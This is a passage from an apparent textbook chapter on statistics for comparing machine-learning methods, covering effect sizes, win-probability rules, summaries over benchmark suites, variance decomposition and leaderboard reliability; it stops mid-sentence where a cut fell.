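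Miranda and colleagues tested trained models on 300 to 500 small tasks per benchmark. They argued that with samples this large, even unimportant differences would be significant in a t-test, so they used d instead. They counted a difference as real if d exceeded one percentage point divided by the pooled standard deviation. But d is the raw difference divided by the same standard deviation, so the standard deviation cancels and the rule only tests whether the raw difference is larger than one percentage point.

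Two of their results show the consequences:

| Benchmark | Pre-training | MAML | d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.58 | No difference |
| Meta-Dataset (a mixture of image collections) | 77.5% | 76.2% | 0.08 | Pre-training better |

On Omniglot, an effect that psychologists would call medium counted as no difference, while on Meta-Dataset, one they would call negligible counted as a win. The values of d differ so much because the standard deviation is about 1.5 points on Omniglot, where both methods solve nearly every task, and about 15 points on Meta-Dataset, where the tasks vary in difficulty. In this study, d depends as much on the mixture of test tasks as on the two methods.

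The rule also ignores uncertainty. If the methods faced independent samples of tasks, the 95% interval for the Omniglot gap runs from about 0.7 to 1.1 points, entirely above zero. The interval for Meta-Dataset runs from −0.6 to 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain that gap. A one-point minimum is a reasonable way to exclude trivial gains, but readers still need an interval to judge whether a gap could be due to chance.

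On Meta-Dataset, the sign of the difference also changed with the training seeds. Miranda and colleagues made four comparisons with MAML taking five adaptation steps, and d was 0.08, −0.04, −0.06 and 0.02. Other benchmarks provide stronger evidence for their broader conclusion that pre-training does not always outperform MAML. On bird photographs, for example, one version of MAML scored 85.7% and pre-training scored 78.5%, giving a d of −1.04, where a negative value favors MAML.

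### Labels from psychology

Jacob Cohen, the psychologist d is named after, proposed calling values of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Machine-learning papers often adopt these labels, and some base decisions on them. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) examines whether models that find the faulty file behind a bug report benefit from training on other software projects, and it counts a benefit as practical only if d is at least 0.5. One model, BLAZE, met this threshold on one measure of ranking quality (0.53) and missed it on another (0.49). Each score came from a single run, and a difference of 0.04 in d is far too small to justify opposite conclusions.

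Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, divides the gain by its standard deviation across datasets and uses a d of 0.2 as the minimum for a meaningful lead. At that threshold, the gap is only a fifth as large as the variation between tasks, although Oh describes it as slightly larger. The label "small" would also mean something different if the divisor were the standard deviation across seeds or test questions, as the 0.8-point example shows.

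Other fields have replaced Cohen's labels with their own. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* lists one set of thresholds for sport science and another for studies of resistance training. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, suggests comparing an effect with others in the literature, and warns that a small d can still be important. Such comparisons are hard to make in machine learning because effect sizes remain largely unexplored there, according to *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025). Until researchers have gathered enough effect sizes, the consequences of an error are a better guide to whether a gain matters. An increase from 98% to 99% may matter a great deal in a system that handles millions of requests, regardless of its d.

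### A decision rule for P(A>B)

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule that combines significance with size. The researcher trains methods A and B on the same series of random data splits, counts how often A wins, and uses the bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for P(A>B). The result is significant if the whole interval is above 0.5, and meaningful if the interval's upper end reaches 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks, and they expect the community to settle the final value. With normally distributed scores and independent runs, a P(A>B) of 0.75 corresponds to a d of about 0.95.

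They tested the rule by simulating pairs of methods whose true P(A>B) ranged from 0.4 to 1. They counted a claim of improvement as a false positive if the true value was 0.5 or less, and a failure to detect an improvement as a false negative if the true value was above 0.75.

| Decision method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs | Under 5% | About 90% |
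| P(A>B) rule with 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

Comparing single runs gave the most false positives and still missed about three-quarters of the meaningful improvements. Comparing averages missed even more. To count as better in the simulation, A's average had to lead by about two standard deviations, a threshold that Bouthillier and colleagues set to match the average published improvement. That lead corresponds to a P(A>B) of 0.92, so the method was bound to miss most improvements with a P(A>B) between 0.75 and 0.92. They acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem, and that a t-test would adjust it to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is therefore good evidence against requiring a fixed lead, but it doesn't show that counting wins is better than a t-test.

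For the number of runs per method, they use a formula that simplifies to

N ≈ 1.8/(γ − 0.5)²

where γ is the threshold for a meaningful result. It allows 5% false positives and 5% false negatives. A threshold of 0.75 requires 29 runs of each method, 0.6 requires about 180, and 0.55 more than 700. The formula assumes a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in only 29 pairs uses less information, and its power at a true value of 0.75 is about 83% instead of 95%.

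The second half of the rule calls a result meaningful if the *upper* end of the interval exceeds 0.75, which means only that the data don't rule out a large improvement. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, the estimate is 69% and the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so the result counts as both significant and meaningful even though the estimate is below 75%. With fewer than about 60 pairs, the interval is so wide that any significant result passes the second test. With large samples, a significant result can fail it. If A wins 300 of 500 pairs, the interval runs from about 56% to 64%, and the rule correctly treats the gain as real but too small. A researcher who wants to claim that P(A>B) is at least 0.75 should require the lower end to exceed that value, which would take 26 wins out of 29.

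Pairing also changes what P(A>B) measures. With a d of 0.8, a random run of A beats an independent run of B 71% of the time. If the two runs share a data split and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, A wins 79% of the time, because an easy or hard split affects both methods. The same gain therefore passes the threshold only when the runs are paired, so a paper that reports P(A>B) needs to state whether they were.

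Other thresholds are in use, but some apply to the share of datasets on which A wins, not the probability that a single run of A beats a single run of B. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) recommends 0.70 for comparisons over many datasets. Oh requires A to win on more than 60% of datasets and calls this more lenient than the 0.75 of Bouthillier and colleagues. If A's mean score is 0.1 points higher than B's on every dataset, A wins on 100% of them, even if seeds move each score by a full point and a single run of A beats a single run of B only about 53% of the time.

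## Summarising a difference over many tasks

One way to summarise results over many datasets is to report the share on which method A wins. Researchers usually want a single number because a benchmark suite can contain dozens of tasks, and readers can't easily weigh that many results at once. But every summary leaves something out, and the choice of summary can determine which method ranks first.

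### How the summary can change the winner

Scores on different tasks often have different scales. If good players score about 30 points in one video game and 30,000 in another, a plain average depends almost entirely on the second game. Researchers therefore normalise the scores first. For Atari games, the usual formula is

normalised score = (agent's score − random score)/(human score − random score)

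The table shows invented scores for two methods on five games, normalised so that a program that presses buttons at random gets 0 and an average human player gets 1.

| Game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| **Mean** | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| **Median** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Interquartile mean** | 0.50 | 0.63 |

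A has the higher mean only because of game 5. Without it, A's mean would be 0.40 and B's 0.58. A also has the higher median, but the median depends only on the middle score, so A's would still be 0.60 if it had scored zero on games 1 and 2. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores (here, one score at each end) and averages the rest. B has the higher interquartile mean, and it also scores higher on three of the five games.

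Real suites contain tasks as extreme as game 5. Agarwal and colleagues report that two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, a score that high on one game adds at least 0.9 to the mean, while human-level play on every game would give a mean of 1.

The choice of reference scores can also change which method leads. If the human player's lead over random play in game 5 had been ten times as large, A would have scored 0.6 there and B 0.12. The means would then be 0.44 for A and 0.48 for B, so B would lead even though neither method played differently. Papers on Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, often expressed scores relative to PPO's, and a few games then dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

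### What 100 runs showed about published medians

Agarwal et al. also studied how much a summary changes from one set of runs to another. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most earlier papers used three or five runs per game and reported the median of the 26 average scores. Agarwal et al. trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those 100 runs to see what a paper with that many runs might have reported.

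The medians varied so much that some published values were far from what the algorithm would score on average. DER had a lower published median than OTR but was probably the better algorithm. Comparing medians reliably on this benchmark took about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. In a test with artificially raised scores, detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

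The sample median is also biased, so it is wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose a suite has three games. A method always scores 0.2 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and on the third it scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. The true averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.3. With a single run, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.3 half the time, or 0.25 on average. More runs shrink this bias, so medians from papers with different numbers of runs are not quite comparable. For SPR, the newest of the five algorithms, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100. That is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ, another of the five.

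Some published gains came from a change in how researchers scored the runs. CURL reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training, while the usual practice is to report performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results. SUNRISE reported the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues did the same for DER with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on training, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage. Extra runs can't correct for this, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average however often the experiment is repeated.

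### The rliable tools

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues put together a set of tools for three to ten runs per task and released them as a software library, rliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still recommends two of them, the interquartile mean and the performance profile. The tools work as follows:

1. **Stratified bootstrap.** For each task separately, draw as many runs as there are, with replacement. Calculate the summary from all the drawn scores, and repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.
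2. **Interquartile mean.** Pool the scores from all runs and tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With ten runs on 26 games, this averages the middle 130 of 260 scores.
3. **Performance profile.** For every possible threshold, plot the share of runs that score above it. In the invented example, 60% of A's scores and all of B's exceed 0.3, but 20% of A's and none of B's exceed 2. The curves cross, so neither method is better at every level.
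4. **Optimality gap.** Average the amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, and count any score above the target as a shortfall of zero. The gap is 0.48 for A and 0.34 for B, and lower is better.
5. **Average probability of improvement.** Calculate P(A>B) on each task and average the results over tasks.

With few runs per task, the bootstrap remains somewhat unreliable even when a suite has many tasks. Across 26 games, overestimates of the spread on some games largely offset underestimates on others, but the standard error is still too small. A nominal 95% interval for the mean should therefore contain the true value about 92% of the time with five runs per game, and 89% with three. Agarwal et al. found that five to ten runs per game were enough for summaries of the whole suite, while the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30.

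The interquartile mean varied much less with the number of runs than the median did. Going from three runs to 100 changed SPR's expected interquartile mean by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05. However, if a method nearly always fails on the hardest games, those scores all fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out, so a large improvement on a few of those games may barely change it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the average of the lowest quarter of scores when hard tasks are the main interest.

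They applied the tools to earlier claims on several benchmarks. On Procgen, with ten runs per game, they calculated the average probability of improvement for pairs of algorithms where a paper had claimed that one beat the other. Some of the claimed improvements were only 50 to 70% likely. The probability that UCB-DrAC would beat PLR, an algorithm it had supposedly improved on, was between 40 and 50%.

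A true advantage of half a standard deviation on every game would produce a probability of improvement of 64%, which is not the same as a 64% chance that the new method is better. With 160 runs of each method, the evidence for such an advantage could be strong. The Procgen result shows that many improvements were small compared with the variation between runs, and only the confidence intervals can show which of them may not be real.

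### Treating datasets as the sample

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the tasks fixed, whereas an older tradition treats the tasks as the sample. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, counts each dataset as one observation, so a comparison on 14 datasets has a sample size of 14 however many runs produced each score. Demšar objects to averaging accuracies across datasets because 80% may be excellent on one and poor on another, and recommends rank-based tests instead.

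Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses. Demšar's example compares C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, with and without tuning of one hyperparameter. The ranks of the tuned version's wins add up to 93 and those of its losses to 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so it is significant here.

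A simpler option is the sign test, which counts only wins. The tuned version won on 11 of the 14 datasets, counting one of two ties as a win. Demšar calls this significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The critical values in the paper's table are labelled two-sided but are those of a one-sided test.

Some researchers count a win only when the difference on that dataset is statistically significant, and Demšar gives a good argument against this. If A beat B on all of 1,000 datasets but no single difference was significant, the count would be zero, even though 1,000 wins could hardly be luck.

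For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. The test showed that some of four versions of C4.5 differed. A follow-up test of all pairs could not identify which ones, because the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and significance required 1.25. Comparing only the three tuned versions with the untuned one, which takes fewer tests, showed that two tuned versions were better than the untuned one.

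Ten years later, Demšar co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which argues for abandoning such tests on the grounds that researchers want to know how probable it is that one method is better, and a p-value doesn't give that probability. Its Bayesian alternative starts from a weak initial assumption about the differences and updates it with the data to give probabilities. The paper also defines a region of practical equivalence, so that a difference of less than one percentage point of accuracy counts as no difference. The table shows three of its comparisons on 54 datasets, with the probability that each outcome is the dominant one.

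| Comparison | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| J48 and J48 grafted | Below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show the main advantage of the approach. The difference between the two versions of J48, a decision-tree program, is statistically significant but too small to matter. The difference between AODE and hidden naive Bayes, two refinements of a simple probabilistic classifier, is not significant, and the Bayesian analysis adds evidence that they are about equally good.

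The 90% in the first row does not mean that a user with a new dataset has a 90% chance of gaining more than a point by using AODE. AODE was better by more than one point on only 24 of the 54 datasets, naive Bayes was on three, and the two were within a point of each other on the other 27. The Bayesian test gives such a high figure because, like Wilcoxon's, it averages the differences from pairs of datasets, and a few large gains (one of 16.9 points) push many of those averages above one point. Benavoli and colleagues prefer a second, hierarchical model that also accounts for how precisely each dataset's difference is known, which lowers the figure to 72%.

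### Treating each task as a study

A third approach uses meta-analysis. *Ranger* (Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter, 2023) presents a toolkit that treats each task in a suite as a separate study. For each task, it calculates an effect size and a variance from the scores on individual test examples. It then combines the effect sizes with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between tasks and gives more weight to precise estimates. The output is a forest plot, a chart with one row per task and a final row for the combined effect. In each task's row, a marker shows the effect, the marker's size reflects its weight, and a line shows the confidence interval.

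Their first example compares BERT, a language model, with the smaller DistilBERT on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks. They left out two tasks because the official score is a correlation, which can't be computed for a single example. On the remaining seven, DistilBERT was slightly worse overall, and the interval excluded zero. It did much better than BERT on WNLI and much worse on RTE, but both estimates were imprecise, so each received less than 2% of the weight. A plain average would have given each task a seventh.

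Sertkan and colleagues describe the overall loss as 2%, but they measured effects in standardised units, so the figure is probably 0.02 standard deviations. For right-or-wrong answers, that would be at most one percentage point of accuracy. The variances come only from test examples, so the narrow interval applies to these two trained classifiers and not to new training runs. Each task's weight depends on how precisely the researchers measured its effect, regardless of how much the task matters to users.

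### What the tasks stand for

The three approaches can disagree about the same scores because they make different assumptions about where the tasks came from.

| Approach | What it treats as a random sample | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified bootstrap | Runs | New runs on the same tasks |
| Wilcoxon and Friedman tests | Datasets | Other datasets of the same kind |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Datasets, and the data splits within each | A new dataset of the same kind |
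| Ranger | Tasks, and the test examples within each | The average effect over similar tasks |

Researchers usually pick datasets that are public, popular or convenient rather than sampling them at random, so "datasets of the same kind" has no clear meaning. The datasets are also not always independent. The 54 in Benavoli and colleagues' example include three versions of an artificial puzzle called "monks" and three of a solar-flare problem, and a method that does well on one version will probably do well on the others. Treating the tasks as fixed avoids assuming that they are a random, independent sample, but the conclusion then applies only to the suite. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the games themselves, and the intervals became much wider.

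### Summaries of language-model benchmarks

Most language-model scores are percentages, so no single task can dominate the mean as James Bond does, but the choice of summary can still change how models rank. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on the same reading questions in 12 languages and simulated 1,000 repetitions. Clarus-7B had a higher arithmetic mean than gemma2-9B in about three-quarters of the repetitions, but gemma2-9B had the higher geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, in 95%. Clarus-7B's scores were more uneven, and the geometric mean penalises low scores more heavily.

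The choice of mean sometimes hardly affects a ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by several kinds of mean over three categories. Replacing its default, the harmonic mean, with the arithmetic or geometric mean gave almost the same order and moved no model by more than three places.

Many leaderboards use a rank-based summary called the mean win rate. It is the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on directly to put it in first place. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, it typically took 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the mean and 12 under the median. The median required only 12 because a model can score badly on nearly half the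 tasks without lowering its median.

A weakness of rank-based summaries is that the order of two models can depend on which others are included. Suppose model B beats model A on two of three tasks. If we add two models that finish below both on those tasks but between A and B on the third, A's average rank is 1.67 and B's is 2, so A moves ahead of B even though no score has changed.

Uncertainty is harder to calculate for language models that act as agents, because their tests have several layers. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) extended the bootstrap to models that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. Their benchmark has 387 scenarios in 15 apps. Each scenario can run with different data and visual designs, and a model attempts each version 20 times. In a simulation based on their results, a nominal 95% interval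 contained the true score 17% of the time when they resampled only the repeated attempts, 56% when they also resampled the versions, and 95% when they resampled the scenarios as well.

With the full method, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. D'Oro and colleagues regard the apps as a chosen set and never resample them, so even the widest interval does not cover how the models would do on an app outside these fifteen.

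Sälevä and colleagues measured how much that last step can weaken a result. They compared models that find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages, and divided each difference by its standard error. They call this ratio an effect size, although it grows with the amount of data. For one model's lead of 12.2 points, the ratio was 42 with the datasets fixed and 3.6 when each simulated comparison drew ten of the 61 at random. For a lead of 2.0 points, it fell from 4.0 to 1.4, below the value of about 2 needed for significance. Much of the fall comes from using ten datasets instead of 61. By a rough calculation, resampling all 61 would give ratios of about 8 and 3, so both leads would remain significant, but with far less certainty than when the datasets are fixed.

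## Measuring how much each experimental choice matters

Resampling the datasets shows how much a conclusion depends on the tasks in a suite. Researchers may also want to know how much it depends on every other choice, such as the learning rate, the network, the code and the seed. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which fails when the effect of one setting depends on another. Statisticians call this an interaction.

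Suppose a researcher can choose a small or large network and a high or low learning rate. The table shows invented accuracies, each averaged over several runs.

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Large network | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 75 |

Starting from the small network and the high learning rate, changing only the network lowers accuracy to 60, and changing only the learning rate lowers it to 76. A researcher who tested only these two changes would keep the original settings and miss the best combination, which scores 84.

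### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) avoids this mistake by using a crossed experiment, in which researchers run every combination of settings. It splits each score into four parts:

1. The overall average is 75.
2. Small networks average 78 and large ones 72, so the network's effect is +3 or −3.
3. The learning rate's effect is +5 if it is low and −5 if it is high.
4. The interaction is whatever remains. For the large network and low learning rate, the first three parts predict 75 − 3 + 5 = 77. The score is 84, so the interaction is +7. In the other three cells it is also +7 or −7.

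The squares of the three effects are 9, 25 and 49, which add up to 83, the variance of the four scores. The interaction accounts for 59% of the variance, the learning rate for 30% and the network for 11%. The large network is 20 points worse at one learning rate and 8 points better at the other, so a reader who saw only the 11% might wrongly conclude that network size hardly matters.

Each combination needs repeated runs, because a single run of each does not show whether an apparent interaction is noise. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the estimated interaction of 7 falls from 2 with one run per combination to 0.9 with five.

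### Functional ANOVA for many hyperparameters

Crossed experiments soon become too large to run. Ten hyperparameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations. In *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (2014), Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed how to estimate the same shares of variance from a much smaller number of trials. Their method, functional ANOVA, works as follows:

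1. Collect the settings and scores from a hyperparameter search.
2. Fit a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict the score for any setting, including untried ones.
3. For each hyperparameter, average the predictions over all values of the others. The result is a curve of average score against that hyperparameter.
4. Divide the variance of the curve by the total variance of the predictions. This share is the hyperparameter's importance.
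5. Do the same for pairs of hyperparameters, after subtracting their separate effects, to measure interactions.

Step 3 is fast because each tree divides the settings into boxes and predicts one score per box, so the average is a weighted sum over the boxes.

The shares depend on the ranges the researcher searched. If the score changes in a straight line with some setting, doubling that setting's range quadruples the variance it causes in the score. If the range includes learning rates so high that training fails, the learning rate will look decisive, even if it hardly matters among the values anyone would use. The forest's predictions are also least reliable where the search tried few settings, and automatic searches run most of their trials near the best settings they have found.

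### Mixed-effects models

Functional ANOVA usually starts from one overall score per trial, so it can't show whether a setting helps on some test examples and hurts on others. A linear mixed-effects model can, because it uses the score on each example. Researchers model the things they want to compare directly, such as method A and method B, as fixed effects, and the things they treat as samples from a larger population, such as test sentences or seeds, as random effects. The main result for a random effect is its variance component, the variance that this source adds to the scores.

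Mixed models also work with uneven data. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) compared search models on 30 datasets. They chose a mixed model over ANOVA because the datasets had very different numbers of queries and each query belonged to only one dataset.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) gives the most detailed demonstration for comparing two methods. It re-examines BART+R3F, a way of fine-tuning the language model BART to summarise texts, which a leaderboard website had ranked as the best method on a collection of news articles. BART+R3F adds a penalty to training, and a hyperparameter called λ sets the penalty's strength. The original BART+R3F paper listed three possible values of λ and two kinds of random noise but didn't specify which combination produced the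 published score.

Hagmann and colleagues trained BART+R3F with five seeds for each of the six combinations, or 30 configurations in total, and trained the baseline with 18 seeds. To test for a difference between the methods, they fitted two mixed models to the scores of individual summaries and compared the fits. One model had a separate average for each method, and the other had a common average. Both included a random effect for each article, so an article that was hard for both methods did not count as noise.

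Which method scored higher depended on which configurations the comparison included. Between the best versions of each method, BART+R3F beat the baseline by 44.72 to 44.15 on Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, but the standardised difference was only 0.10. Over all configurations, the baseline won by 44.15 to 41.06, a standardised difference of 0.38. Both p-values were below 0.0001.

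The variance components explain the reversal. The table gives each source's percentage of the variance in BART+R3F's scores on two Rouge measures.

| Source | Rouge-1 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 55.8 | 47.9 |
| λ | 15.0 | 28.4 |
| Seed | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kind of noise | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Everything else, including interactions | 27.1 | 23.4 |

On Rouge-1, λ contributed a standard deviation of about 5 points and the seed about 1 point. The researchers would have learned almost nothing about the main source of variation by running more seeds. Scores on a related measure were lower with λ = 0.1 than with the two smaller values, especially for articles that were easy to read and those with rare words.

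The reversal does not prove that BART+R3F is worse than the baseline. Hagmann and colleagues varied only the seed for the baseline, so only BART+R3F's average included bad settings. The comparison over all configurations estimates what a user would get by picking λ at random from the three published values. Anyone who tuned λ first would probably avoid 0.1. The result is strong evidence against the claim that BART+R3F makes training less sensitive to hyperparameters, which was its inventors' aim.

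Hagmann and colleagues call the article's share of the variance a reliability coefficient. By a common convention, 56% is moderate and 48% is poor. This coefficient measures how consistently the scores separate easy articles from hard ones, not how consistently they separate methods. A more varied set of articles would raise the coefficient without making BART+R3F any more stable.

### Multiverse analysis

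Multiverse analysis tests whether a conclusion holds in every defensible version of an experiment. Psychologists developed it because two careful researchers can analyse the same data differently. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination, and reports how often the conclusion holds and which choices reverse it. In the two-by-two example, the claim that large networks are better holds at one learning rate and fails at the other, which reporting only the averages, 72 against 78, would hide.

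Samuel Bell and colleagues adapted the method to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). Many choices, such as the learning rate, are continuous, so nobody can run every combination. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the results of untried combinations and ran new experiments where its predictions were most uncertain, whereas an ordinary hyperparameter search would try the most promising settings. They applied the method to two disputes, over the merits of adaptive optimisers and over how the learning rate affects training with large batches.

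| Method | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | All combinations of a few settings, with repeated runs | Share of variance for each setting and interaction |
| Functional ANOVA | Many trials from a hyperparameter search | The same shares, estimated from predicted scores |
| Mixed-effects model | Scores on single test examples under several configurations, even if some combinations are missing | A test of the difference between methods, and a variance component for each source |
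| Multiverse analysis | Results for every defensible combination, or enough of them to predict the rest | How widely a conclusion holds, and which choices reverse it |

### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

Variance components can also help researchers design the next experiment. Generalisability theory, which educational researchers developed to study test scores, uses them to predict how reliable a measurement would be with more questions, more examiners or more of any other factor that varies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to leaderboards for AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions, so its leaderboard score reflects both.

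For a ranking of models, the reliability with a given number of tasks and scaffolds is

reliability = M / (M + MT/tasks + MS/scaffolds + R/(tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variance between models in lasting ability. MT is the variance from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks, and MS is the same for particular scaffolds. R is the residual variance. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the formula uses log-odds, and R takes the standard value of 3.29 for that scale. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives every model equally, because that doesn't change the ranking.

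Suppose M = 1, MT = 1 and MS = 0.5. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033) = 0.77

The scaffold term of 0.25 is by far the largest source of error. Unlimited tasks would remove only the other two terms, so reliability could rise only to 1/1.25 = 0.80. A fixed hyperparameter search similarly limits how much repeated runs can improve reliability. Testing with six scaffolds and 50 tasks would raise reliability to 0.90. Using six scaffolds and 17 tasks instead of two scaffolds and 50 tasks would raise it to 0.85 with almost the same number of attempts.

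Reliability is the squared correlation between the observed scores and the models' lasting abilities. If both are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.77 means that the leaderboard ranks about 84% of pairs of models in the right order. The figure is about 90% for a reliability of 0.90 and about 63% for 0.15, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances from 29,923 attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold combinations had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark, but for rankings of the underlying models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, which already had 300 tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

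The two sets of figures are consistent. A company choosing a particular combination of model and scaffold wants to know how well that combination works, so differences between scaffolds are relevant. In a claim about the models themselves, an advantage that appears with only one scaffold counts as error. A leaderboard can therefore be excellent for choosing a product even if it is nearly useless for deciding which laboratory has the better model.

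The best way to spend an evaluation budget also depends on the claim. Hardy and colleagues estimated that, for ranking models across many kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, and they estimated that a balanced selection of tasks would have been about as reliable for $19,000. As a check, they compared the models' estimated abilities with rankings on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

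These reliabilities apply only to the models tested. If a new generation of models were closer in ability, with M = 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability in the worked example would fall from 0.77 to 0.45, even with the same test.

### Different programs for the same idea

Scores can also vary with the program that implements an idea, as Henderson and colleagues found when they ran the same algorithm from three codebases. Automated research makes this variation easier to measure because an AI system can implement the same idea many times. Such a system typically proposes several ideas, writes a program for each and continues with the one that scores best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best score is good evidence for the idea or only for that program.

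They wrote fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as stopping training early or filtering out some input features. Language models then made 3,048 attempts to implement the ideas on 31 classification tasks. In the largest experiment, which covered 18 tasks, they collected five programs per idea to choose a winner and another twelve to test the idea afresh. They did this under both a bounded procedure, which allowed the model only a few calls and repairs, and an agentic procedure, which let it read and edit files over a longer session.

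Among programs that a language-model judge considered faithful to the idea, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.2 points under the bounded procedure and 1.0 under the agentic one. In a typical case, twelve programs for one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same 160 questions, a difference of two questions. The seed mattered less. Depending on the experiment, 69 to 83% of programs with complete results had the same accuracy with all three seeds.

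Next, they compared the winning program with new implementations of the same idea on new test data. The results below are for when the system chose the idea by its average over five programs and then kept the best of the five.

| Gain over the baseline, in points of accuracy | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh implementations of the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
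| Premium, with 95% interval | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

More than half of each gain therefore came from the selected program, not the idea. Part of this premium arose because crashed programs counted as large losses. Among faithful programs with complete results, the premium was 0.29 points under one procedure and 0.33 under the agentic one. A few tasks also dominate the averages. The median premium over tasks was about 0.03 points under either procedure, and removing one task reduced the agentic premium among faithful programs from 0.33 to 0.01. Selected code is probably somewhat better than a fresh attempt on average, but the difference was negligible for most of these tasks.

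Ning and colleagues found no significant effects in their main tests, which they had specified in advance. They tested whether a system chooses better ideas when it averages the results of five programs per idea instead of relying on one, and whether it should judge an idea by the average or the best of three programs. After adjustment for multiple tests, every p-value was at least 0.56. For the bounded procedure, the estimated benefit of five programs over one was 0.00 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34. That interval includes benefits as large as many published improvements, so the study doesn't show that extra programs are useless for choosing ideas.

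To estimate an idea's average quality precisely, a researcher must divide the budget between new implementations and repeated seeds. With J implementations and K seeds for each, the variance of the average is

P/J + S/(JK)

where P is the variance between programs and S the variance between seeds. If writing a program costs w and running one seed costs r, the total cost is J(w + Kr). For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

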